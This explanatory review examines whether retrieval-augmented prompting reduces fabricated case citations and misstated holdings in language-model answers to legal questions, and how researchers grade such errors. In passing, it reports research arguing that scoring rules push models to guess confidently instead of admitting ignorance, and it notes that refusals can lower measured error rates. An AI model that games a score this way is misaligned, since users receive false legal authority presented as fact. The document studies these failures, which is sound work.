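# Does retrieval-augmented prompting reduce fabricated or inaccurate content in language-model answers to legal questions?

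## What is retrieval-augmented prompting, and why might it help with legal questions?

In retrieval-augmented prompting, a search program finds passages relevant to a question in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt, the text from which a language model works. A language model is the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The alternative is direct generation, in which the model receives only the question and answers from what it learned in training. Researchers also call the two methods open-book and closed-book answering, and they call a system that searches before it writes a RAG system, for retrieval-augmented generation. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced that term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* for a system that answered general-knowledge questions using Wikipedia.

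Lawyers became interested in the method because of false citations. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted fake decisions and quotations generated by ChatGPT. Judges have since penalised many other lawyers, and people representing themselves, for citing authorities that do not exist or do not support their arguments (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). A system that looks up the law before answering seems the obvious remedy.

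### The legal background

Legislators cannot foresee every situation, so they write parts of the laws they pass, called statutes, in general terms and leave the courts to work out what those terms cover. Lawyers call such terms open-textured. Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Legal Concepts with Augmented Large Language Models (GPT-4)*, use the example of a US shipping statute under which the government may require vessels to carry "navigation equipment". Courts decide case by case whether a given device counts.

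A court decision sets out the facts of a dispute, the result and the judges' reasons. Its holding is the ruling on the legal point that decided the case. A dissent, the opinion of a judge who disagreed with the result, appears in the same document but is not binding. A decision that later courts follow is a precedent. Courts must often follow the precedents of higher courts, and sometimes their own, but only within a jurisdiction, meaning the territory and subject matter over which a court or legislature has authority. For example, a ruling from Ontario does not bind a judge in Texas. Courts can also overrule a precedent, which ends its force but leaves its text unchanged in legal databases. The US Supreme Court did this in 2022, when *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* on abortion.

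Judges and lawyers back their statements of law with citations, most often to earlier decisions. A US case citation, such as *Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984), gives the parties, the volume (466) and series (U.S.) of printed reports, the first page (668), and the year.

An invented example can help compare the two methods. In the fictional state of Westmark, a statute requires landlords to return a tenant's deposit "within a reasonable time" after the lease ends. A tenant asks, "My landlord still has my deposit 60 days after I moved out. Is that too long?" The statute alone does not answer this question because "reasonable time" has no precise meaning, so the answer depends on what Westmark's courts have decided.

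### Answering from memory

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing among the continuations that its training has made probable. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Afterwards, the model retains any one court decision only as a small effect on those parameters, with no stored copy of the decision to consult.

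Predicting the next word is sometimes enough to produce a correct answer. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence with the year "1776". When the training text doesn't establish an answer so firmly, the model still produces fluent prose in the same way, but that prose may be false. Asked about the Westmark deposit, a model might write that the state's courts treat 30 days as reasonable and cite *Harlow v. Dace*, 212 Westmark 340 (1994), a case that does not exist. The 30 days could come from deposit laws elsewhere, and the citation follows the standard format.

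A language model can easily produce the form of a citation because citations follow a pattern and its training text contains a great many of them. But that pattern doesn't determine the particular numbers, and nobody could work out from the facts of *Strickland* that its report begins on page 668 without having seen the number. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026), a test of legal citation, includes a Kentucky decision cited as 972 S.W.2d 485 when the correct volume is 973, an error that a reader could not spot by eye.

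In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze mathematically why models get arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, wrong. They consider a model that has completed only its first stage of training and whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. They prove that its error rate on arbitrary facts must be at least about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, less some small corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an admission of ignorance, so guessing can only raise the score.

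It is less clear how far this theory covers case citations. An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), found no statistical reason for first-stage training to produce false versions of facts that tend to appear more than once, such as references to books and articles. Leading precedents appear in hundreds of later opinions. In practice, though, appearing twice does not seem to be enough for a model to recall a fact reliably. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents deal with it. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on computer science papers and found near-verbatim recall only for papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations. The threshold may differ for court decisions, but few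 of them are cited that often. Models may handle statutes better than cases. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of mentions of precedents in model answers were false or misquoted, compared with 14.8% of mentions of statutes.

Language models can easily imitate legal citations, but often not exactly. US lawyers follow a fussy citation manual, the *Bluebook*, and the models in *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) produced a fully compliant citation only 42.6% of the time. A busy reader may still accept a citation with errors that a specialist editor would mark up.

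### Answering from retrieved passages

Court decisions are long, so with the other method, the builders of a system split them into passages before anyone asks a question. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) divided a criminal law manual for judges in the Australian state of Victoria along its chapters and sections into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tried passages of 1,024 to 8,192 characters on Canadian decisions, breaking the text at line ends and full stops where possible, with neighbouring passages overlapping by 128 characters. Savelka and colleagues used single sentences.

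The length of the retrieved passages matters in law because the meaning of a sentence can depend on its context. A sentence saying that 60 days is reasonable could be the court's holding or the losing side's argument, and only the surrounding text shows which. Longer passages keep that context but also include irrelevant text. In the Canadian tests, they generally did better, though not with every model.

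When a question arrives, the system ranks the passages. The classic formula, BM25, scores each passage by the words it shares with the question, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Repeating a word raises the score, but by less each time. Under a common setting, a word that occurs *n* times in a passage of average length adds its rarity weight multiplied by *n* × 2.2 / (*n* + 1.2). This multiplier is 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two, and never more than 2.2. The formula discounts longer passages because they contain more words of every kind.

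Suppose the Westmark Supreme Court held in *Ortiz v. Bell* (2011, also invented) that "a lessor who alleges no damage must refund the security within 45 days". The tenant wrote "landlord" and "deposit" where the court wrote "lessor" and "security". The only word of any weight the two texts share is "days", so BM25 ranks the passage low.

**Ranking by meaning.** Embeddings are meant to close that gap. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for every passage in advance and one for the question when it arrives. Lewis and colleagues compared the lists by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products, with higher sums ranking higher. Because "lessor" and "landlord" have similar embeddings, *Ortiz* moves up the ranking.

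Neither method is consistently better. Embeddings clearly outperformed BM25 on the Canadian questions, which simulate queries from lawyers and lay people. *When Rules Learn* (2026) found that BM25 did better on a collection of Chinese cases, even against embedding models with extra training on legal text. Some systems therefore combine the two. Others add a reranker, another model that takes the question together with each candidate passage and scores the pair. Zhao and colleagues retrieved four times as many passages as they meant to keep, then had a reranker choose among them.

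The system adds the top few passages from its search, often five or ten, to the prompt. Savelka and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without retrieval, using similar prompts. Both contained the statute, the phrase to explain and instructions for the answer, but the retrieval version also listed sentences from court decisions, each followed by its citation. Savelka and colleagues changed only the prompt, whereas Lewis and colleagues had trained their search and writing components together.

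The model then generates its answer token by token, as before, but the retrieved passages change which tokens are probable. With *Ortiz* in the prompt, it can generate an answer explaining that 60 days is probably too long, that the state's highest court set a limit of 45 days, and that the conclusion could change if the landlord alleges damage. It can also copy the citation from the prompt, which is far easier than recalling one.

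However, a model that uses retrieval can still answer from memory. On one set of general-knowledge questions, the 2020 system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. This ability was an advantage there, but in a legal answer it means that a statement from memory can appear beside a real citation and look as if it came from the cited source.

### What retrieval could fix, and where it can fail

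The most direct benefit of retrieval is that it supplies knowledge the model lacks. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of commercial legal research tools, gives the example of the year of a decision. A model may well recall the right year for *Brown v. Board of Education*, the famous school segregation case, but for an obscure case it may produce only a realistic-looking year. A retrieval system can look the case up. Retrieval could also keep answers up to date, because an operator can add decisions issued after the model was trained without having to retrain it. It also gives the reader sources to check. If the tenant's answer relies on *Ortiz*, a lawyer can open *Ortiz* and read it.

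These benefits depend on the search finding the right passage, and it may find the wrong one. Zhao and colleagues tested a question from someone whose former partner kept entering their home uninvited, even after the police had become involved. Two of the systems returned a passage about police officers entering a murder suspect's home without permission. The passage also involved a home, an uninvited entry and the police, but the police were the ones entering. Decisions are also hard to search because courts may cite them on points of law unrelated to their facts. Butler and Butler give the example of *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which is cited around the world and was about a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it.

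A passage can also be on topic but have no legal force. For example, a dissenting judge in *Ortiz* might have written, "60 days after a tenant has moved out is not too long for a landlord to keep a deposit." BM25 and embeddings would both probably rank that sentence above the holding because it matches the tenant's question almost word for word. Once the decision is split into pieces, nothing marks the sentence as part of a dissent unless the system labels it. Overruled decisions, rulings from other jurisdictions, and rules that apply only to other people raise the same difficulty. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of a person who has lost a federal lawsuit against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A current rule sets 30 days for ordinary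 civil cases, but its next paragraph allows 60 when a federal agency is a party.

Finally, the model may misread a good passage. The limit in *Ortiz* applies to landlords who allege no damage, and an answer that omits this condition turns a narrow holding into a general rule. Zhao and colleagues found errors of this type among unsupported statements in generated answers. Some confused the general law with the circumstances of a single case, and others confused "shall not" with "may not". Magesh and colleagues point to a further risk when a special rule departs from a general one. If the training text contains far more about the general rule, the model may apply that rule even when the special rule is in the prompt.

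## How often do models get the law wrong when they answer from memory?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of how models answer legal questions from memory. It put more than 200,000 questions about US federal court decisions to each of four models from 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. In the *Journal of Legal Analysis* version, GPT-4 gave wrong answers to 58% of the questions that had a checkable answer, and Llama 2 to 88%. An earlier version, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, described in January 2024, has a higher lowest error rate because it left out GPT-4.

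Newer systems have replaced all four models, but the study is still useful because it details which cases they got wrong. Dahl and colleagues use "hallucination" for any answer that conflicts with the facts of the law. Naming the wrong judge counts as much as inventing a case, so the 58% error rate includes more than fabrications.

### The questions and the checks

The researchers sampled 5,000 decisions from each level of the federal courts (the district courts, where most cases begin, the courts of appeals, and the Supreme Court). They asked fourteen kinds of question. The easiest concerned facts that usually appear at the head of a decision, such as the court, the citation and the author of the opinion. Moderately difficult questions required some knowledge of the text, such as whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's ruling. The hardest concerned things lawyers work out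 by reading, including the holding and whether two decisions agree.

For nine kinds of question, existing records supplied the right answers. No database listed answers for the other five kinds, so the researchers asked each question twice, with a setting that makes a model's output vary, and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. At least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong, but this method misses errors that a model repeats, so it gives only a minimum error rate. For example, GPT-4 tended to reply that a case had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, although the Court often sends cases back to lower courts. Because GPT-4 gave the same reply each time, the method recorded an error rate of only 8%.

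These are GPT-4's error rates on six of the questions, which it received without any sample answers:

| Question about a decision | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 73% | 61% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 95% | 92% |
| What is one case that it cites? | 92% | 93% | 96% |
| What was the core legal question? | at least 57% | at least 81% | at least 76% |
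| What was the central holding? | at least 60% | at least 83% | at least 77% |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive because the question included the case's citation. Only Supreme Court decisions appear in the series abbreviated "U.S.", so the citation revealed the answer.

The true error rate for holdings was probably well above the minimum. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) compared 300 model-written holdings from the study's data with the decisions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database. They could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

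The results also depended on how often a model refused to answer, because Dahl and colleagues did not count refusals as errors. When they asked GPT-4 for a quotation from a court of appeals decision, its error rate was 0.1%, mainly because it declined to give one. When they added three sample questions and answers before the same request, the rate rose to 64%. The headline figure of 58% comes from prompts with such samples. Without them, the models made fewer errors overall, largely because they refused more often.

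### Prominent and obscure cases

Averaged over the questions with checkable answers, every model did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on district court cases. GPT-4's overall error rate for citations was about the same for both because it declined to answer more often about district court cases. The appendix to *Large Legal Fictions* shows that it declined to give a citation for 10% of Supreme Court decisions, 25% of court of appeals decisions and 39% of district court decisions. Most of the citations it did give were still wrong, about 69% for the Supreme Court, 97% for the courts of appeals and 99% for the district courts.

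Models also erred less often on the Supreme Court's more prominent decisions. The researchers measured prominence by PageRank, a score that rises when other much-cited decisions cite a case. For every model except Llama 2, errors dropped sharply in about the top tenth of cases. This fits the evidence that models recall a fact reliably only when many training documents mention it.

Among Supreme Court cases, the models also made the most errors on the oldest and newest and the fewest on those from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice. Models may therefore be weakest on recent changes in the law, where lawyers most need help. Error rates varied less among the regional courts of appeals, with averages from roughly 68% to 76%. The models did relatively well on the courts that cover New York and California but worst on the one in Washington, D.C., which lawyers often consider the most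 influential, so a court's prominence does not fully explain the error rates.

When the models named the wrong judge, they often chose a famous one. Llama 2 attributed far too many opinions to Joseph Story, an early nineteenth-century justice who wrote the well-known *Amistad* opinion. This kind of error is hard to notice because the name is real and plausible.

For most people with a legal problem, obscure cases matter most. Few disputes reach the Supreme Court, and a tenant in a local court needs the decisions that bind that court.

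### False premises and misplaced confidence

People who are new to an area of law often ask questions that rest on a mistake. To test how models respond, Dahl and colleagues asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and asked when the Supreme Court had overruled cases that it had never overruled. In the Westmark example, a similar question would be when the state's highest court overruled *Ortiz v. Bell*, which is still good law. A model that gave a year would be inventing the overruling, and the tenant might give up a strong claim.

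GPT-4's answers accepted the false premise in 69% of the Supreme Court questions about dissents and 53% of those about overrulings. GPT-3.5's rate was lower for dissents (34%) and higher for overrulings (82%), while PaLM 2's answers accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2's answers accepted almost none, but often because they falsely stated that the case or the judge did not exist.

The appendix to *Large Legal Fictions* reports a similar test with invented cases, such as *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, 656 F.3d 262. GPT-3.5 classified 66% of the fake Supreme Court cases and 97% of the fake district court cases as real. GPT-4 classified none of the fake Supreme Court cases and 7% of the fake district court cases as real, but it also classified about a fifth of the real Supreme Court cases as fake. Asking a chatbot whether its own citation is real was therefore nearly useless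 with GPT-3.5 and only somewhat informative with GPT-4.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) found that false premises are especially likely to produce hallucinations, even in systems with retrieval. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that, for people without a lawyer, an answer built on the user's own legal mistake is probably both the most likely bad outcome and the most worrying.

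Confidence would be a useful warning sign if models were less confident when they were wrong. To measure it, Dahl and colleagues asked each question ten times with variable output and counted how many answers matched the model's standard answer. Nine matches out of ten meant a confidence of 90%. They then calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

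ECE = E[ |X − P(correct given X)| ]

X is the confidence. If a model is right on 60% of the questions it answers with 90% confidence, the gap for those questions is 0.30.

The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.06 for PaLM 2, 0.10 for GPT-3.5, 0.19 for GPT-4 and 0.42 for Llama 2, and the models tended to be overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but tended to repeat the ones it made. PaLM 2's figure is low partly because a model that is always wrong but gives a different answer each time has a gap near zero. On citations for court of appeals decisions, PaLM 2 was wrong almost every time and its gap was 0.004. Getting the same answer twice from one of these models was weak evidence that the answer was true.

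### How far has the rate of invented cases fallen?

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence of change over time. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. A typical request described a woman who could not afford a court's filing fees and asked for an objection to a judge's recommendation against her that cited supporting cases. The requests supplied the facts but no case law.

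The models produced more than 8,000 case citations. The researchers counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. For example, one answer cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, which is the reference for *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They checked the citations in both Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database. Using more than one source matters because an incomplete database can make a real case look invented, a problem that *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examines. In another part of their work, Liu and colleagues found that CourtListener could not resolve roughly 10% of real citations.

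By this measure, models have improved greatly since 2023, but not steadily. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false, compared with 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one false one at the GPT-4o rate, and about a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, so lawyers have more to check.

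These rates are not comparable with the 2024 results because Dahl and colleagues chose cases at random, whereas a model drafting a document can choose cases it recalls well. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong citation for 68% of randomly chosen Supreme Court cases but for only about a quarter of the cases in its own drafts, where the median case had been cited more than 500 times. Obscure cases are harder for any given model, but a better model can recall more of them. The GPT-4o models cited much less famous cases, with a median as low as 105 citations, yet one of them had the lowest error rate of all.

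In LegalCiteBench, Chen and colleagues gave 21 models, without search, legal problems based on real US opinions from the past decade and asked for the specific cases that the court had cited. They scored the answers by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the court's citations and adds few others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 6.8 out of 100, and GPT-5-mini scored 1.8. Nearly all low-scoring answers still named specific cases instead of expressing uncertainty.

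A model can score low here without fabricating anything, because it may name a real and relevant case that the court did not cite. The prompt also told the models to list authorities directly, which discouraged refusals. In a follow-up with three small open models, Chen and colleagues added an instruction not to guess. Llama 3.1 8B then declined to give a citation 37% of the time, but Mistral 7B did so less than 2% of the time. Such instructions can reduce invention, but none of the three models became noticeably better at finding the right cases.

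Stronger reasoning does not guarantee better recall. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, 34.7% of the statutes and precedents that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mentioned were false when it had no sample answers to follow. o3 also produced false references more often than the other models tested.

### Real cases with invented content

A citation can be accurate even when the case doesn't support the point it is cited for. In one Pennsylvania lawsuit, a lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real decision, for a rule about identifying defamatory words that the decision does not discuss. Liu and colleagues did not count such errors, misquotations or wrong page numbers in their ChatGPT test, so they describe their error rates as a lower bound.

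Models that invent fewer cases may still misstate the holdings of real ones. A model can reproduce the name and number of a much-cited case without being able to state its holding, because later opinions repeat the citation far more often than they explain the decision. Misstated holdings are also harder to catch. A database lookup can expose a non-existent case, but finding a misrepresented one requires access to the opinion, according to Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and asked it to find planted errors in legal briefs, it caught every non-existent case but missed about one in six misrepresented holdings.

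GPT-4 misstated holdings at very high rates in older tests. Newer models may well do better, but no series of tests seems to track misstated holdings across model generations the way the ChatGPT test tracks invented citations.

### The models of late 2026

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models 500 questions based on Thai court decisions and checked whether the statute sections they cited from memory existed. All 6,157 of Claude Fable 5.1's citations were to real sections. Claude Fable 5.2 made up one section in 4,940 citations, and Gemini 4 Argon made up one in 3,692. Some small open models did far worse, and the worst made up 53% of the sections it cited.

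The best models now almost never invent Thai statute sections, but they do not always cite the right ones. All but one of the proprietary models had F1 scores between 0.26 and 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely their citations matched the court's. Overall quality also varied widely, and a model that already knows the law well has less to gain from retrieval. On the Thai Bar Council's ten-point marking scheme, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 8.04 when the researchers supplied the sections that the court had applied, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest Anthropic model in the test, went from 3.49 to 5.36.

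The same models may be less reliable with case citations. Sections of a legal code are numbered in sequence, so a guessed section number often exists, but a guessed volume and page will rarely match the named case. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of how often the newest models invent court decisions when they answer without search. The most recent model with a published rate appears to be GPT-5.1, which is about a year old.

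## How do researchers decide that a legal answer is fabricated, wrong or incomplete?

Besides checking that cited cases exist, researchers have to decide whether an answer is true, whether its sources support it, and whether it leaves out something important. They have handled these questions differently, so an answer that counts as a hallucination in one study may not in another.

### Grading whole answers

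One method is to show legal experts two answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. Savelka and colleagues compared GPT-4's explanations with and without case law this way. The method needs no answer key, which helps with open-textured terms because two good lawyers may explain the same term differently. But it only ranks the answers, so a system could win 70% of its comparisons and still invent cases in many of its answers if the other system did worse.

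Magesh and colleagues grade each answer in two steps. They first label it correct, incorrect or a refusal. An answer is incorrect if it contains any false information, and a refusal if it declines to answer or doesn't address the question. All other answers count as correct, even those that cover only part of the question.

The second step, applied only to correct answers, is to check the citations for their key factual statements. An answer is grounded if those statements have valid references to relevant legal documents, ungrounded if they have no citation, and misgrounded if the cited source does not support them or does not apply. Magesh and colleagues give the example of the question whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer "yes" is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right. It is misgrounded if it cites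 *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

They then combine the two labels into a final result:

- **Accurate:** the answer is correct and grounded.
- **Hallucinated:** the answer is incorrect, or it is correct but misgrounded.
- **Incomplete:** the answer is a refusal, or it is correct but ungrounded.

They treat an ungrounded answer more leniently than a misgrounded one because it omits the authorities a lawyer needs but makes no false statement about a source. "Incomplete" therefore refers to missing citations, even when the answer covers the whole question. An answer that covers only half the question still counts as accurate if its citations are good.

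Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it follows from the passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues call it grounded only if the law that governs the question supports it. If a search for Ontario law returns a Texas case and the model summarises it faithfully, the answer is grounded in the usual sense but misgrounded under their definition.

Companies that sell legal research tools have sometimes used "hallucination" much more narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", which is true if it means only that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues asked the company's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named *Luther v. Locke*, which a different judge had decided. The answer was false, but the citation was hallucination-free in the narrow sense because the case is real.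 Magesh and colleagues point out that, by this standard, a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and never hallucinate.

The meaning of "hallucination" can vary even within one company. At Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, one executive appeared to use the word only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to responses that "sound plausible but are completely false".

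### Grading each claim

Many researchers split an answer into claims, the smallest statements that someone can check separately, and compare each claim with a trusted text. The text may support the claim, contradict it, or do neither, in which case researchers call the claim neutral. They grade claims separately because a single grade for the whole answer can't distinguish one wrong date from a page of invented law.

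*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* counts both neutral and contradicted claims as hallucinations and reports two main rates:

Claim-level rate = hallucinated claims / all claims

Answer-level rate = answers with at least one hallucinated claim / all answers

Each rate also has a strict version that counts only contradicted claims. The difference matters because a neutral claim may be true.

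The result also depends on which text researchers trust. The rates above use data from *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* by Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), who compare each claim with the retrieved passages and a reference answer approved by a legal expert. They call a claim faithful if the passages support it. If only the reference answer supports it, they call it self-knowledge, because the model must have supplied it from memory. They call a claim a hallucination if neither text supports it.

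Zhao and colleagues use a simpler measure, groundedness, which is the share of claims that at least one retrieved passage supports. A true claim that the model makes from memory lowers this score if no passage supports it. They also report accuracy, the share of claims that the reference answer supports. This measures how closely an answer resembles one expert's answer, so a sound answer based on different cases can score badly. When they examined 25 claims by the model Qwen that the reference answer did not support, they classified only two as hallucinations. Another 20 were too detailed or irrelevant.

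**Completeness.** To measure what an answer leaves out, researchers reverse the comparison and start from the reference answer:

Recall = reference claims that the generated answer contains / all reference claims

Das and colleagues use "claim recall" differently, to mean the share of reference claims that the retrieved passages support. This share measures how much of a full answer the search put in the model's prompt.

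Reference answers are expensive because they take lawyers' time. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) grade answers about contracts without them. They have a language model split each answer into points, label each point as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and list any important points from the contract that are missing. They calculate recall as the number of correct points divided by the total number of correct and missing points.

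### Sorting errors by cause

Butler and Butler want to know which part of a system caused an error. They record whether the retrieved passages support the answer, whether the answer matches the reference answer, and whether the search found the passage that experts had marked as the right one. They then apply three tests in a fixed order:

1. If the passages don't support the answer, it is a hallucination, even if it is true.
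2. If the passages support the answer, but it is wrong and the search missed the marked passage, it is a retrieval error.
3. If the passages support the answer, but it is wrong even though the search found the marked passage, it is a reasoning error.

The researchers put hallucination first because they think a reader can disprove a false answer that has a source but can't confirm a true answer that has none. They don't count a missed passage as an error if the answer is correct and supported, since another passage may contain the same information.

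The order affects the totals. If the search fails and the model supplies the missing information from memory, the answer counts as a hallucination, although a better search might have prevented it.

### One answer, several verdicts

The Westmark tenant's question about the deposit can show how far these methods diverge. Suppose the search finds the deposit statute and the passage containing the holding of *Ortiz v. Bell*. The model then writes an answer with ten claims:

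1. Westmark landlords must return deposits.
2. They must do so within a reasonable time after the lease ends.
3. The statute gives no number of days.
4. The Westmark Supreme Court set a limit in *Ortiz v. Bell*.
5. It decided that case in 2011.
6. The limit is 45 days.
7. The limit applies to landlords who allege no damage.
8. The 45 days run from the end of the lease.
9. A delay of 60 days exceeds the limit.
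10. A tenant must send the landlord a written demand before suing.

All ten claims are true. The answer correctly cites the statute for the first three and *Ortiz* for the next six. It gives no source for the tenth, which appears in neither the retrieved passages nor the reference answer. That claim is important because a tenant who doesn't know about the written demand could lose the case.

The reference answer makes four claims: that landlords must return deposits within a reasonable time after the lease ends, that the Westmark Supreme Court set a limit of 45 days in *Ortiz*, that this limit applies when the landlord alleges no damage, and that a tenant has two years to sue. The model's answer omits the two-year deadline.

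| Method | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Paired preference | None until there is a second answer to compare |
| Narrow vendor definition | Hallucination-free, because both cited sources exist |
| Magesh and colleagues | Incomplete, because claim 10 has no citation |
| Claim-level rate | 10%, because neither text supports claim 10 |
| Answer-level rate | A hallucinated answer |
| Strict rates | 0% of claims and not a hallucinated answer, because nothing contradicts claim 10 |
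| Butler and Butler | Hallucination, because the passages don't support claim 10 |
| Accuracy in Zhao and colleagues | 60%, because the reference answer doesn't support claims 3, 5, 8 and 10 |
| Recall against the reference answer | 75%, because one of four reference claims is missing |
| Recall in Enguehard and colleagues | 91%, with ten correct points and one missing |

The two recall scores differ, although both penalise the same omission. In the formula from Enguehard and colleagues, each additional correct point raises the score, so a longer answer can seem more complete without supplying what was omitted.

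If the model had cited a real but irrelevant case for the tenth claim, Magesh and colleagues would call the whole answer a hallucination. The claim-level rate would stay at 10%, because citations don't affect it. If the reference answer had mentioned the written demand, Das and colleagues would classify the claim as self-knowledge, and the claim-level rate would fall to zero.

Comparing an answer only with the retrieved passages can also hide a serious error. Suppose the search had returned the dissent in *Ortiz* as well, and the model had written only that 60 days is not too long. A retrieved passage supports that answer, so it is grounded in the computer scientists' sense, but it states the opposite of the law. Magesh and colleagues would mark it incorrect. Butler and Butler would call it a reasoning error, because the search had also found the right passage.

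Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a stricter test that would catch such cases. They would judge each claim together with its source and the legal context, including the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. Graders would look only at consequential claims, those that could change what a user does, and choose one of seven labels for the source's support:

- **Direct:** the source states the claim, and its conditions are met.
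- **Inferential:** the claim follows from the source by a legal inference, for example through a definition.
- **Partial:** the source supports only a narrower claim.
- **Contradiction:** the source refutes the claim.
- **No address:** the source is on topic but silent on the claim.
- **Out of scope:** the source does not apply, for example because it comes from another jurisdiction.
- **Unsettled:** valid sources conflict, or none decides the point.

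Graders would also record whether the system should have answered, asked for more facts, corrected the user or declined. Otherwise, a system could get a perfect score by refusing every question. So far, Taranukhin and Shwartz have tried their labels only on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so it isn't clear how often the labels would change the verdict on a real system. They estimate that a test with 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work.

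### Why long answers fail more often

An answer-level rate depends on length as well as accuracy, just as a document with more citations is more likely to contain a false one. If every claim has the same probability *p* of being a hallucination, and errors are independent, the chance that an answer with *M* claims contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, GPT-5 with BM25 search had a claim-level hallucination rate of 1.5% on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Its answers contained 17.9 claims on average. At that length, the formula gives about a 24% chance that an answer contains a hallucination, compared with 7% for an answer with five claims.

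The observed answer-level rate was 20.1%, lower than the formula predicts, partly because errors tended to occur together. Of the 30 answers with a hallucinated claim, half had more than one.

GPT-4 with an embedding search had the same answer-level rate of 20.1% on these questions, but its claim-level rate was twice as high, at 3.0%. Its answers were much shorter, averaging 6.9 claims. A lawyer would find an error in about one answer in five from either system, but GPT-5 gave far more supported information per error, so neither rate alone is enough to choose between them.

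Length also complicates comparisons of commercial tools. Answers from Westlaw's tool averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and Magesh and colleagues note that the longer answers gave Westlaw's tool more opportunities to hallucinate.

### How far do human graders agree?

Magesh and colleagues graded every answer by hand. To test their grading scheme, they gave a sample of 48 answers to another grader, who had seen the written criteria but not the original grades. This grader chose the same final label for 41 of them (85.4%).

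Two people would sometimes agree even if they assigned labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Magesh and colleagues report 0.77, which is good for a task that requires legal judgement. Still, the graders disagreed on about one answer in seven, so a gap of a few percentage points between two tools could reflect the grading.

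Graders tend to agree more when they have a clear standard. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, two graders had official answers and the relevant legal documents, and their kappa was 0.88.

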